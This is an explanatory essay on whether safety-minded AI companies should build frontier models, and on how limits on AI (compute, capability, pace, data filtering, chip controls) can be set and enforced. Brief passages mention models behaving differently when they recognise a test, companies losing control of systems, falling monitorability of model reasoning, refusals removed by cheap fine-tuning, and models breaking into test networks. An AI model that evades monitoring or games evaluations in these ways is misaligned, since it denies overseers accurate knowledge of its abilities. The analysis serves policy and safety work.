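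Refusing also has important side effects. Glover's scientist could do useful research instead, which the person who took the job might never have done. A refusal on principle could make weapons research less respectable, and the scientist could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some side effects become what Glover calls spirals, in which each person's choice influences the next person's. A respected researcher who refused to work on frontier AI might start one, and so might a respected company that decided to join the race. Glover admits that side effects do not always favour refusal. A scientist with no influence and a family to support might have good reason to take the job.

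Another objection is that going ahead while others hold back is unfair. Glover thinks this depends on whether it leaves anyone else worse off. On this view, it is unfair to stop helping to push a car, because the others must push harder, but not to stay at home on election day, because that makes voting no harder for anyone. Pomona College's teaching notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) reply that unfairness may be bad even when it leaves nobody worse off. An AI company that raced ahead of cautious rivals would be unfair on either view, because it would take their customers.

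The claim that someone else will do it may also be false. The careers charity 80,000 Hours once promoted the idea that workers are replaceable, but it gave the idea less weight in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (80,000 Hours, 2015). When someone turns down a skilled job, the employer often can't find a suitable substitute and leaves the job empty. If a leading AI company closed, its rivals would probably do much of the same work eventually, but perhaps months later, which would give defenders more time.

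### Consequences and complicity

Some people would refuse to develop AI even if refusing made no difference. Their reason would be the one Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn gave in his Nobel lecture, where he wrote that the lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him.

Glover is wary of this principle. He discusses an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which soldiers are about to shoot 20 captives but offer to free 19 if a visitor will shoot one. Glover thinks that a visitor who refuses on principle is putting his own moral purity ahead of 19 lives. Glover could still admire a visitor who couldn't bring himself to shoot, because judging a person's character is different from judging what the person should do.

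Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues that an accomplice to a wrong must contribute to it causally, by influencing what the main wrongdoer does. If a criminal uses a careful developer's model to break into a hospital, the developer has contributed to the break-in, even if another company's model would have worked equally well. The availability of other models affects whether the hospital is worse off rather than whether the developer was involved.

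People who abstain from developing AI may not be blameless. Gardner thinks that failing to prevent a wrong can make a person an accomplice, though it often does not, because people are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's. A careful developer who could easily have displaced a reckless one, but chose not to, might therefore share some responsibility for the harm the reckless one caused.

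The philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved from a charitable funder to the AI developer Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he accepts that working for a harmful institution could have good results and still be wrong, but his intuition is that some people who do so are acting rightly. He also thinks that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify the risk of building it. In his view, the only viable justification is that someone else might build it anyway.

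Carlsmith is thinking mainly about loss of control, which he believes could destroy humanity's future. Most misuse would do less damage, so a developer worried only about misuse could also defend its work by pointing to the good its models do.

### Replacing a careless developer or adding a competitor

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), the philosopher William MacAskill gives the replaceability argument a precise form. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, her work makes a difference of one life a week. By the same subtraction, someone in a harmful job makes the world better if they do less harm than their replacement would have. MacAskill's example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than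 another manager would have.

A careful AI company hopes to do good from a similar position, but there are two differences. Schindler helped partly by producing less, whereas an AI company has to keep up with the leaders if it wants to influence them. MacAskill's argument also assumes that people compete for a limited number of jobs, so taking one keeps somebody else out, but a new AI company may not displace another.

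In an earlier illustration, three developers each had a 5% chance per year of releasing a dangerous capability. Suppose a more careful developer, with a 1% chance per year, is deciding whether to take part. Assume also that the developers' chances are independent.

| What happens | Chance of at least one release in a year |
|---|---|
| The careful developer stays out | 14.3% |
| It replaces one of the three | 10.7% |
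| It joins them, and they do not change | 15.1% |
| It joins them, and its example lowers their chances to 4% each | 12.4% |
| It joins them, and competition raises their chances to 6% each | 17.8% |

The newcomer's own caution matters less here than its effect on the other developers. If it joins without replacing anyone, it has to lower their chances from 5% to below about 4.7% to make up for the risk it adds. This is a small reduction, so a Race to the Top would not need a large effect to be worthwhile. But if the newcomer made the others hastier by a similarly small amount, it would make matters worse.

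The table leaves out timing. Suppose, again for illustration, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% with a careless developer in the lead and 8% if a careful one displaces it. The careful developer's entry also makes dangerous capabilities arrive earlier, when defences are less ready. Taking part then reduces the risk only if the earlier arrival adds less than 2 percentage points. If each month of lost preparation added a quarter of a point, eight months would cancel the benefit.

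A company that enters the race cannot be sure it will displace another. If it has a 50% chance of doing so, the expected benefit falls to one percentage point, and *x* must be below 1 for its entry to do more good than harm. If it displaces nobody and has no good influence on the other companies, any acceleration makes its entry harmful.

### Whether safety-minded companies have sped up the race

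Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A leading company can pull others towards better practices, but it also gives them a reason to hurry. Carlsmith says Anthropic's researchers have played a meaningful part in speeding up AI, and cites Amodei's work on early GPT models as an example.

If followers learn from the leader, a careful company that reaches a capability first also helps careless companies reach it sooner. GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview quickly, which fits this worry. Defenders had early access in the meantime, but nobody knows when GLM-5.3 would have appeared if Anthropic had held back.

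There is also evidence that Anthropic has shown restraint. Carlsmith believes that it has in the past made sacrifices to avoid pushing the frontier, and Amodei says that it has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Carlsmith feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he warns that this comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, since many of them might be improving safety elsewhere.

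People disagree about whether Anthropic has kept to its own standards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. Critics complained that Anthropic had weakened the policy's security requirements so that they no longer covered theft by employees with access to the model weights. Carlsmith had not studied the change closely and thought it might have been reasonable, but he still took it as a sign that voluntary policies offer limited protection, especially as competition increases.

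Almost all of this testimony comes from two people who work for Anthropic, so their admissions, which go against their interests, are more convincing than their praise. Amodei's account of recruitment is plausible evidence that rivals notice good practices, but rivals could become interested in a practice without adopting it, or adopt it and then drop it when it becomes expensive.

Even when companies change course together, the cause can be unclear. In July 2026, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace AI development. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the message. This might be a Race to the Top, but it followed months of cybersecurity scares and incidents in which the companies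 lost control of their own systems, and these might have persuaded OpenAI without any example from Anthropic. The record so far therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic's existence has raised or lowered the risk of misuse.

### Whether anyone has to race

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has argued that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *The Selfish Moratorium*, which summarises a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues, quotes this view and questions whether it applies to superintelligence.

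Grace tests the idea of a forced race with simple games. In an ordinary arms race, two players each own ten units of wealth, and building weapons costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has, so each does better by building whatever the other does. Grace then adds a 50% chance that any building destroys everything for both players. One player's average result now depends on both choices:

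| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Player builds** | −6 | −1 |
| **Player holds back** | −10 | 0 |

With Grace's payoffs, building AI is always better if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and holding back is always better if it is above 90%. In between, the best choice is to do whatever the rival does. Grace stresses that she made the numbers up. She argues that people can't tell whether they are in an arms race until they have estimated the danger.

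Carlsmith reaches a similar result in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if one's own country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. It makes sense to rush if the rival is certain to rush, but probably not if the rival would also wait. He compares this to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and each will settle for smaller prey if he expects the others to desert him. Leaders who assume that their rivals will rush may therefore cause the race they fear. But the comparison no longer holds if one side doesn't believe in the danger and would rush whatever the other does.

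Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, a race to build it makes war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy more likely. Some Americans expect that advantage and want to reach superintelligence first because of it, so the paper treats their usual reason for racing as a reason not to. Katzke and Futerman think each side would prefer to cooperate if it could trust the other.

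All these arguments work best when building AI endangers the builder. With most misuse, the harm falls mainly on other people. A company that releases a hacking model may gain customers while hospitals suffer the attacks, so its situation is closer to an ordinary arms race. Information about the danger might persuade a company not to destroy itself, but it would often take a law to make it protect other people. A pandemic is an exception, because it could reach every company and country.

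Grace also doubts that careful developers need to be ahead. In one of her models, a rival puts all its effort into speed, and half of the careful player's safety work also helps the rival. The careful player does best to work only on safety and let the rival win, because losing to a fairly safe rival is better than winning unsafely. She warns that her models have many flaws, and this result depends on the rival using the safety work. In practice, a company could publish ways to detect misuse without building the most capable model, though it might need access to such a model to test them.

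A lead in AI may not last long either. An article in Lawfare argues that AI competition, unlike a race, has no finish line, and that AI knowledge leaks and rivals quickly copy it. A careful company that wanted to stay ahead would have to keep making advances, and each one might help the companies behind it.

### When a careful developer would stop

The argument for taking part in AI development applies however dangerous the next model is. Someone else may build it, and greater danger seems to make it more important that a careful company builds it first. A company that always followed this reasoning would build everything a careless company would, only with better testing. Critics therefore say that "careful" means nothing unless the developer would stop at some point.

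Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it was impossible to build AI safely. That is a limit in principle, but it depends on the beliefs of people whose income comes from building AI. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

One reader of his announcement asked whether investors would replace Amodei with someone who would maximise profits. The reader understood that, as of November 2024, a trust controlled three of the company's five board seats, so investors could not dismiss Amodei by themselves. But a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the trust's powers first.

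MacAskill considers a similar problem for people who take well-paid jobs to give the money away. Colleagues may gradually change these people's values, and they may end up keeping the money. He suggests they publicly announce their intention to donate, so that backing out would be embarrassing, or sign a legally binding deed. An AI company could likewise publish its stopping point before reaching it.

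A company's lead determines how long it can stop without losing influence. Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", or slowing down while still ahead, from dropping out, which means accepting that others will overtake it. A company five months ahead can spend up to five months on safety and remain level with its rivals. If a safety problem takes two years to solve, the company has to drop out or persuade its rivals to stop too. A developer willing only to burn its lead has therefore not said what it will do about problems that take longer than that to solve.

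### What would make the argument fail

The argument assumes that governments cannot stop the other developers. Choussat and Khoja dispute the common claim that the United States must race because it could not check whether China was slowing down. If they are right, a careful company might do more good by supporting an agreement than by trying to stay ahead. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he wants companies and governments to slow development and has proposed laws to help them do it.

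One company's caution may also do little if another is careless. A criminal whom Claude refuses to help can try an open-weight model, so the risk depends largely on the least protected model that is good enough for the attack. Unless careful developers can change what others release, their safeguards may only give defenders a few more months to prepare.

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne raise the possibility that safety measures make things worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, so she would fall further. They define an AI failure as an event that kills at least 10,000 people. If such a failure is certain to happen at some point, and failures are worse when AI is more powerful, they argue, then safety measures that delay the first failure make that failure more destructive.

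One reply is that safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt it, because safety measures depend on fallible people and become harder to improve as they approach perfection. For misuse, a stronger reply is that people can use the delay safeguards provide to reduce the damage. An attack with a more powerful model might kill fewer people if, by then, governments had stockpiled masks and hospitals had offline backups. But if safeguards merely kept AI out of the news while nobody prepared, the delay could make the eventual harm worse, as in the comparison with the climber. The premise that safeguards are certain to fail also needs as much support as any other claim of inevitability.

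A careful company might also give in to competitive pressure. Suppose its new model fails the company's safety tests, but it releases the model anyway because a rival is about to release something similar. The company would then have done what a careless developer would have done, and it would have sped up the race without reducing risk to make up for it.

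## How limits on AI can be set in advance

An AI company that states its limits in advance can still give in to competitive pressure, but outsiders can see when it does. Nobody can say exactly when a company has broken a promise that was only to be careful.

### What makes a limit known

A speed limit on a road is a familiar example of a known limit. A sign gives the number before the driver gets there, a camera measures the car's speed, the police allow a little for errors in the camera, a court settles disputes, and a speeding driver pays a fine. A limit on AI needs the same five features:

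- somebody states it before anyone reaches it;
- a test can show whether a developer has crossed it;
- it leaves a margin for errors in the test;
- it names who decides whether a developer has crossed it;
- crossing it has a consequence.

"We will not release a dangerous model" has only the first of these. The margin matters more for AI than for cars, because a developer can't take back a model's weights if it discovers its mistake after publishing them.

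Developers and governments can limit several different things. The examples below are illustrations, not existing rules.

| Kind of limit | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | No training run above 10^26 operations | How many operations the training used |
| Capability threshold | No release without extra safeguards if a model can break into well-defended networks | What the model can do |
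| Prohibited use or behaviour | No help with making a pathogen; no disabling of monitoring | What users request and what the model does |
| Excluded knowledge | No training on instructions for making viruses more infectious | What the training data contains |
| Limit on pace | No much stronger model for 90 days | How quickly capabilities grow |

### Compute thresholds

*Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024) proposed hard caps on the total number of operations used to train a single neural network and on how fast the trained network may run. Governments would set the caps nationally and internationally, and security features in the chips would help check compliance. Aguirre estimated that GPT-4 took about 10^25 operations to train, and that a system needs 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second to process text as fast as a person. He wanted to stop near those levels because nobody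 knows how much further AI can go before people lose control of it.

The speed cap is meant to keep people in charge, since they cannot supervise a system that works far faster than they do. It would do less against misuse, because a criminal could run a thousand copies of a model, each at the permitted speed.

The main advantage of a training cap is that a developer can obey it without building the dangerous model. The developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts, but can learn what the model can do only by training it. Aguirre argues that it is dangerous to build a system before deciding whether it is safe, because a finished model creates pressure to use it and a temptation to leak or steal it.

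A cap still needs rules for counting operations. A chip's performance can vary tenfold or more depending on how precisely it stores each number, so Aguirre suggests using 16-bit arithmetic as the standard. He also notes that a developer can train a new model with far fewer operations by starting from an existing model or using one to teach the new one. A developer could therefore evade the cap by training in stages, unless the count includes the operations that went into the older model.

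The most serious weakness of caps on computation is that a fixed number of operations achieves more each year. Aguirre himself expected better algorithms and data to produce considerably more capable systems from the same amount of computation. He saw this as a reason people would lose little by accepting the caps, but it also means the caps would not stop dangerous capabilities from growing.

If algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, then after *t* years a run at a fixed cap *C* achieves what once took *C* × *g*^*t* operations. To hold capability constant, a government has to lower the cap to *C* / *g*^*t*. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a cap of 10^26 operations changes as follows. The costs assume, for illustration, that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour throughout.

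| Years | What a run at 10^26 would once have taken | Cap that holds capability constant | Cost of a run at that lower cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | $139 million |
| 1 | 6 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $23 million |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $3.9 million |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $0.6 million |

After two years the cap would be well below what GPT-4 needed, and the government would have to watch everyone with $4 million to spend on computing. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, the cap after two years would be 2.5 × 10^25, which is much easier to enforce. A compute threshold therefore depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, which nobody knows precisely.

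Anthropic's figures suggest that caps on training compute have already lost much of their effect. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records. A cap of 10^26 would have permitted them.

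When Anthropic supported California's SB 53, it called the threshold of 10^26 FLOPs a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for regulating large developers' models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the July attack on Hugging Face outside the rules. He believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than most of its rivals and so expects the lower threshold to affect it more, which makes the recommendation more credible. But if progress is sixfold a year, a tenfold reduction makes up for only about 15 months of it.

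The disclosure also worries people who hope for an international agreement based on monitoring large computing clusters. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, fears that smaller clusters outside such an agreement may soon be enough to train dangerous models, or may be already. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement applies to most Claude models, so the strongest may have used more than 10^26. If so, a compute threshold would still catch the first model with a new capability, but not the models that later reproduce it with less compute. The threshold would therefore help in deciding which new models need testing, but would not reliably keep a capability out of reach.

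### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, regardless of how much it cost to train. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. Its example is the ability to help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has used a threshold like this, and a higher one for models that would substantially help a state's weapons programme. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a higher risk of severe harm if the company did nothing to reduce that risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has "High" and "Critical" levels.

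These descriptions become known limits only when somebody turns them into tests. For biological weapons, the Frontier Model Forum suggests an uplift trial in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack. The developer also has to say before the trial how large a difference would count. "Significantly help" could mean a 10% improvement or a tenfold one, and a company that sets the threshold after seeing the results can choose the one it prefers.

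A test can also miss an ability that the model has, sometimes by chance. Suppose a model can take over a network in 10% of attempts. It will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time (0.9^10), and testers would need 29 attempts to bring the chance of seeing only failures below 5%. An attacker who makes hundreds of attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once.

Testers may also stop too soon. On AISI's hardest simulated network, the median successful attempt by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours, so a tester who ended each attempt after a day would have recorded at least half of the successes as failures. Users may later find better instructions for the model, connect it to specialised tools or let several copies check each other's work. AI companies use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out a model's full ability, and nobody can prove that they have done enough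 of it.

Further training can reveal still more capability. In Kaplan's figures, three Claude models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet) performed almost the same at the end of pre-training, but their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability were 130, 133 and 140. A company that tested only the first would have underestimated what further training could achieve from a similar starting point. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on this problem.

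A developer can allow for these errors by acting before a model reaches a dangerous score. If better tools have typically added 20 points to a hacking score, and 60 points would be dangerous, the developer should act at 40. The developer can also test often enough that no model jumps past the threshold between two tests. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in 2024, aimed for a new round of tests whenever "effective compute" (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) had grown sixfold. With computation growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving sixfold, effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, so a new round would be due about every six months. Open-weight models have recently caught up with the leading models in less time than that.

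### The "Critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity has been tested more publicly than any other capability threshold. Before any of its models reached that level, the company defined it as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", in the words of OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this capability in its coming model, Astra. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the company paused some work and slowed the model's development. It acted on preliminary evidence, as a margin for error requires. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described tighter security for its research systems, more alignment research and wider monitoring of the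 reasoning that models write down as they work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing bill.

On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led testing, the model found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working exploits for them. A skilled researcher may need weeks just to find one such flaw in a well-maintained browser. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated only High. Unlike a High model, a Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release, according to a Korean analysis, *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델* (2026).

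OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that same week, about a month after the pause, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. OpenAI's framework required it to add safeguards at the "Critical" level, where many people would expect a company to stop, and OpenAI itself decided whether it had added enough.

Outside evidence came three months later from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had spent five months building, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra broke into the network in all 11 attempts that ran to the end. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had also rated Critical, succeeded in all 12, and its median success took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.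 So on this test, at least, the line between High and Critical matched a real difference between models.

AISI judged that the results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. The results are not conclusive, because the definition of Critical refers to many well-protected systems and Zero Energy is only one. Zero Energy also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026), so the test measured what the models can do rather than what OpenAI lets the public do with them.

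The Critical rating did well on three of the five conditions (being stated beforehand, testing and the margin). It did worse on who decides, because OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, while Astra was close to the threshold. The revision may have been an improvement, since the attack on Hugging Face had exposed gaps, but a developer that can rewrite a limit as a model approaches it can also loosen it. The consequence was also weak, because it depended on safeguards of doubtful quality. InfoQ notes that OpenAI's own documents reported a substantial decline in how well people can monitor the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI had just expanded that kind of monitoring.

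### Prohibited uses and behaviours

Some limits apply to particular acts, however capable the model is. A developer can forbid users from seeking help with a pathogen and forbid the model from disabling its own monitoring. Aguirre lists some systems that he thinks are risky even to develop, including general-purpose hacking systems and programs designed to copy themselves onto other people's computers.

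Developers can test for a forbidden behaviour before release. OpenAI, for example, gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises that contained a honeypot, a decoy that a well-behaved model should leave alone. Passing is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the model would behave in a situation the testers never thought of.

Testing for forbidden uses has to continue after release, and false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, 100 of them with would-be attackers. A monitor that catches 95% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would produce 95 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones. The developer must either demand stronger evidence before acting, which means missing more attackers, or block many legitimate scientists and security testers.

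Developers usually respond to a forbidden use by closing the user's account, which works only while they run the service. Aguirre therefore wanted strong restrictions on which models developers may publish, even those below his caps.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training data

A developer can search the training data for dangerous material and remove it before training begins. A model that never learns how to make a pathogen, for example, doesn't need to be trained to refuse to explain it. Unlike a refusal or an account ban, filtering the data may still give some protection after the weights become public.

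In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested the method by training language models on text with material about biological threats filtered out, then trying to teach them the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the relevant text, far more than models protected in other ways. The filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities. Ordinary refusals are much easier to remove. Esvelt made an open-weight model helpful with pandemic agents using only a few hundred dollars of extra training.

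The main weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody supplies it, for instance by pasting in a scientific paper or connecting the model to a search engine. Filtering therefore hinders a trained biologist, who knows which papers matter, less than it hinders a novice. The models in the study were also small, and a more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

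Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a limit that is easy to state in advance and fairly easy to check, because an auditor can search the data. The developer leaves a margin by also removing related topics, which makes the model somewhat less useful to medical users. However, the developer has to decide what to remove before training, and a model that turns out to contain too much dangerous knowledge may need retraining from the beginning. Filtering suits biology better than hacking, because hacking skill grows out of ordinary programming.

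### Limits on pace

Some proposals would control how quickly AI advances without setting a final stopping point. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. A perplexity of 20 is roughly equivalent to choosing the next word from 20 equally likely options, so a lower score means better prediction.

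Progress on this measure has recently sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Developers would reach a limit set 0.05 below the best existing model in over two years at the old rate, but in less than four months at the new one. Such a limit takes effect whenever a model reaches it, so it adjusts automatically to faster progress, unlike a rule that reviews models every two years.

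Perplexity doesn't reflect any training done after pre-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed Pachocki's proposal but pointed out that perplexity doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3 model, yet o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-4.5 scored 137. Kaplan warns that if pre-training is limited, developers might do more reinforcement learning, which could create other safety problems. Anthropic would rather combine tests of finished models with measures of how well they can evade monitoring and how much of the work of building new models they do.

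Developers could also cheat by giving a capable model a high perplexity. Perplexity depends on the probability a model gives to each piece of text that actually comes next, and a single probability of zero makes it infinite. A model that never produced the letter Z would therefore have infinite perplexity on any text containing one, even though it might be extremely capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give this example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They concede that anyone would notice it, but worry about subtler tricks that only auditors with access to the training methods and data could detect. They also note that Pachocki doesn't name anyone to judge whether a company has crossed a limit.

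Larsen and colleagues also object that if companies may not train stronger models but keep discovering better methods, they will build up a stock of unused methods. This matters especially for misuse, because someone could steal or leak those methods, and less careful developers could then advance quickly. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would do more good than harm, and would like it to limit research on better training methods as well.

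Another approach is to limit the inputs to AI research, such as computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log how they use their chips and devote fewer of them to making models more capable. In their example, the share of a company's computing used for this purpose falls from 66% to 20%, while 51% serves customers. They acknowledge that simple logs would be too unreliable if companies were determined to cheat, and estimate that further measures could keep the error to about 6%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the company's own figures for its use of computing, but reporting that use does not limit it unless someone also sets a maximum.

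Amodei proposes legal speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human control, such as a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one. A waiting period is easy to define and time, but the main difficulty is deciding which models are "much stronger", which again requires a capability test.

### Allowing for the lag

A capability that a company safely permits in a closed model today may be available to everyone within months. In hacking, open-weight models have recently lagged closed ones by about four to seven months. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September 2026, so if that lag holds, an open-weight model could match its ability to break into Zero Energy between January and April 2027. OpenAI's monitoring and account bans would have no effect on people who used that model.

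A limit meant to prevent misuse must take effect before a dangerous capability first appears. Suppose hospitals need 12 months to prepare for a new kind of attack, and open-weight models match closed ones after five months. Hospitals would then need a warning at least seven months before any closed model has the capability. If the limit is triggered only once a closed model has the capability, hospitals get only five months to prepare, even if the first developer's safeguards are perfect.

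Developers could provide that warning by setting an earlier threshold at a weaker form of the same skill. For example, preparations for a model that can break into a well-defended network could begin once a model can break into a poorly defended one. Mythos Preview did the easier task in April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, could do the harder one. A warning in April would have given defenders about five months before the closed model came out and perhaps another four to seven before an open-weight equivalent. The interval might be much shorter next time.

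For biology, even a year of warning may be too little, because some defences take several years to build. A threshold that lets a company create a dangerous capability and then guard it would make sense only if similar limits applied to everyone who could reproduce it. Otherwise, it is safer to set the limit before training, by filtering the data or deciding not to build the model.

Rivals' actions can also directly weaken a company's limits. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the change and judged that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves little if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But if every company had such a clause, the least careful developer could lead the others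 to relax their safeguards, including those for capabilities that its own model did not yet have.

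## How limits on AI can be enforced

If a company may relax its safeguards whenever a rival ignores them, someone outside both companies has to hold them to the same rule. Governments are the obvious candidates, but chip makers, cloud companies and firms that sell DNA can also enforce limits by refusing to supply what a developer or an attacker needs.

| Where | Who acts | What they can check | Whom it mainly stops |
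|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Governments, chip makers, cloud companies | Who owns the chips, where they are, how much power a site uses | States and companies that want to train a frontier model |
| The developer | The company, auditors, regulators | Test results, security, whether the company follows its own rules | Thieves and disloyal staff |
| Release of weights | The developer, or a government that can forbid publication | What the model can do before it becomes public | Anyone who cannot train or steal a model |
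| Hosted access | The developer, cloud companies | Who the users are and what they ask for | Lone individuals and criminals with no good alternative |
| Physical inputs | Sellers of DNA, chemicals and laboratory equipment | The order and the customer | People trying to make a biological or chemical weapon |

A criminal who has downloaded a capable hacking model no longer depends on anyone listed in the table. Someone who has downloaded a model that explains how to make a virus still has to buy materials, so the seller may still be able to stop the attack. Chip controls have little direct effect on either person, since neither trains models, but they limit who can produce a dangerous model that might later spread.

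### Compute security, information security and safeguards

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose enforcing limits at several of these points at once. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They want to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Their plan combines compute security, information security and AI security, which is their term for safeguards on the models.

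Compute security means treating advanced chips the way governments treat enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres to check the chips against the declared inventory. Tamper-evident cameras would monitor the chips between visits, and satellites would search for undeclared sites. Officials would also verify that owners had scrapped their obsolete chips instead of reselling them.

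Timing a chip's replies could also help to verify its location. A computer at a known location sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than two milliseconds, the chip must be within about 300 kilometres. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem nearer. The chip would have to sign its replies with a secret key, or another device could reply in its place. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest chips that stop working without regular authorisation, or that cannot connect to chips outside an approved list. They expect these features to reduce smuggling rather than end it.

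Information security protects model weights and unpublished research. They deliberately recommend less than the highest standard for this. They want companies to be able to stop well-resourced terrorists from stealing a model and employees from leaking one out of principle, but they think that keeping out a superpower's spies could take years and drive away the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. They also think that publicly releasing weights that could help make weapons of mass destruction could be a greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists could use them too.

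AI security covers refusals, filters on requests and answers, and identity checks. A virologist who proves who she is could get help that a new anonymous account could not. Governments would have to test the safeguards, partly because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is secret. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer legal liability to licensing. The law would presume a developer partly responsible if somebody used its model to do great harm, which would give the developer a reason to keep improving its safeguards. But a company can lose no more than it owns, and a pandemic could cost far more than that, so the threat of damages would be too small for the worst cases.

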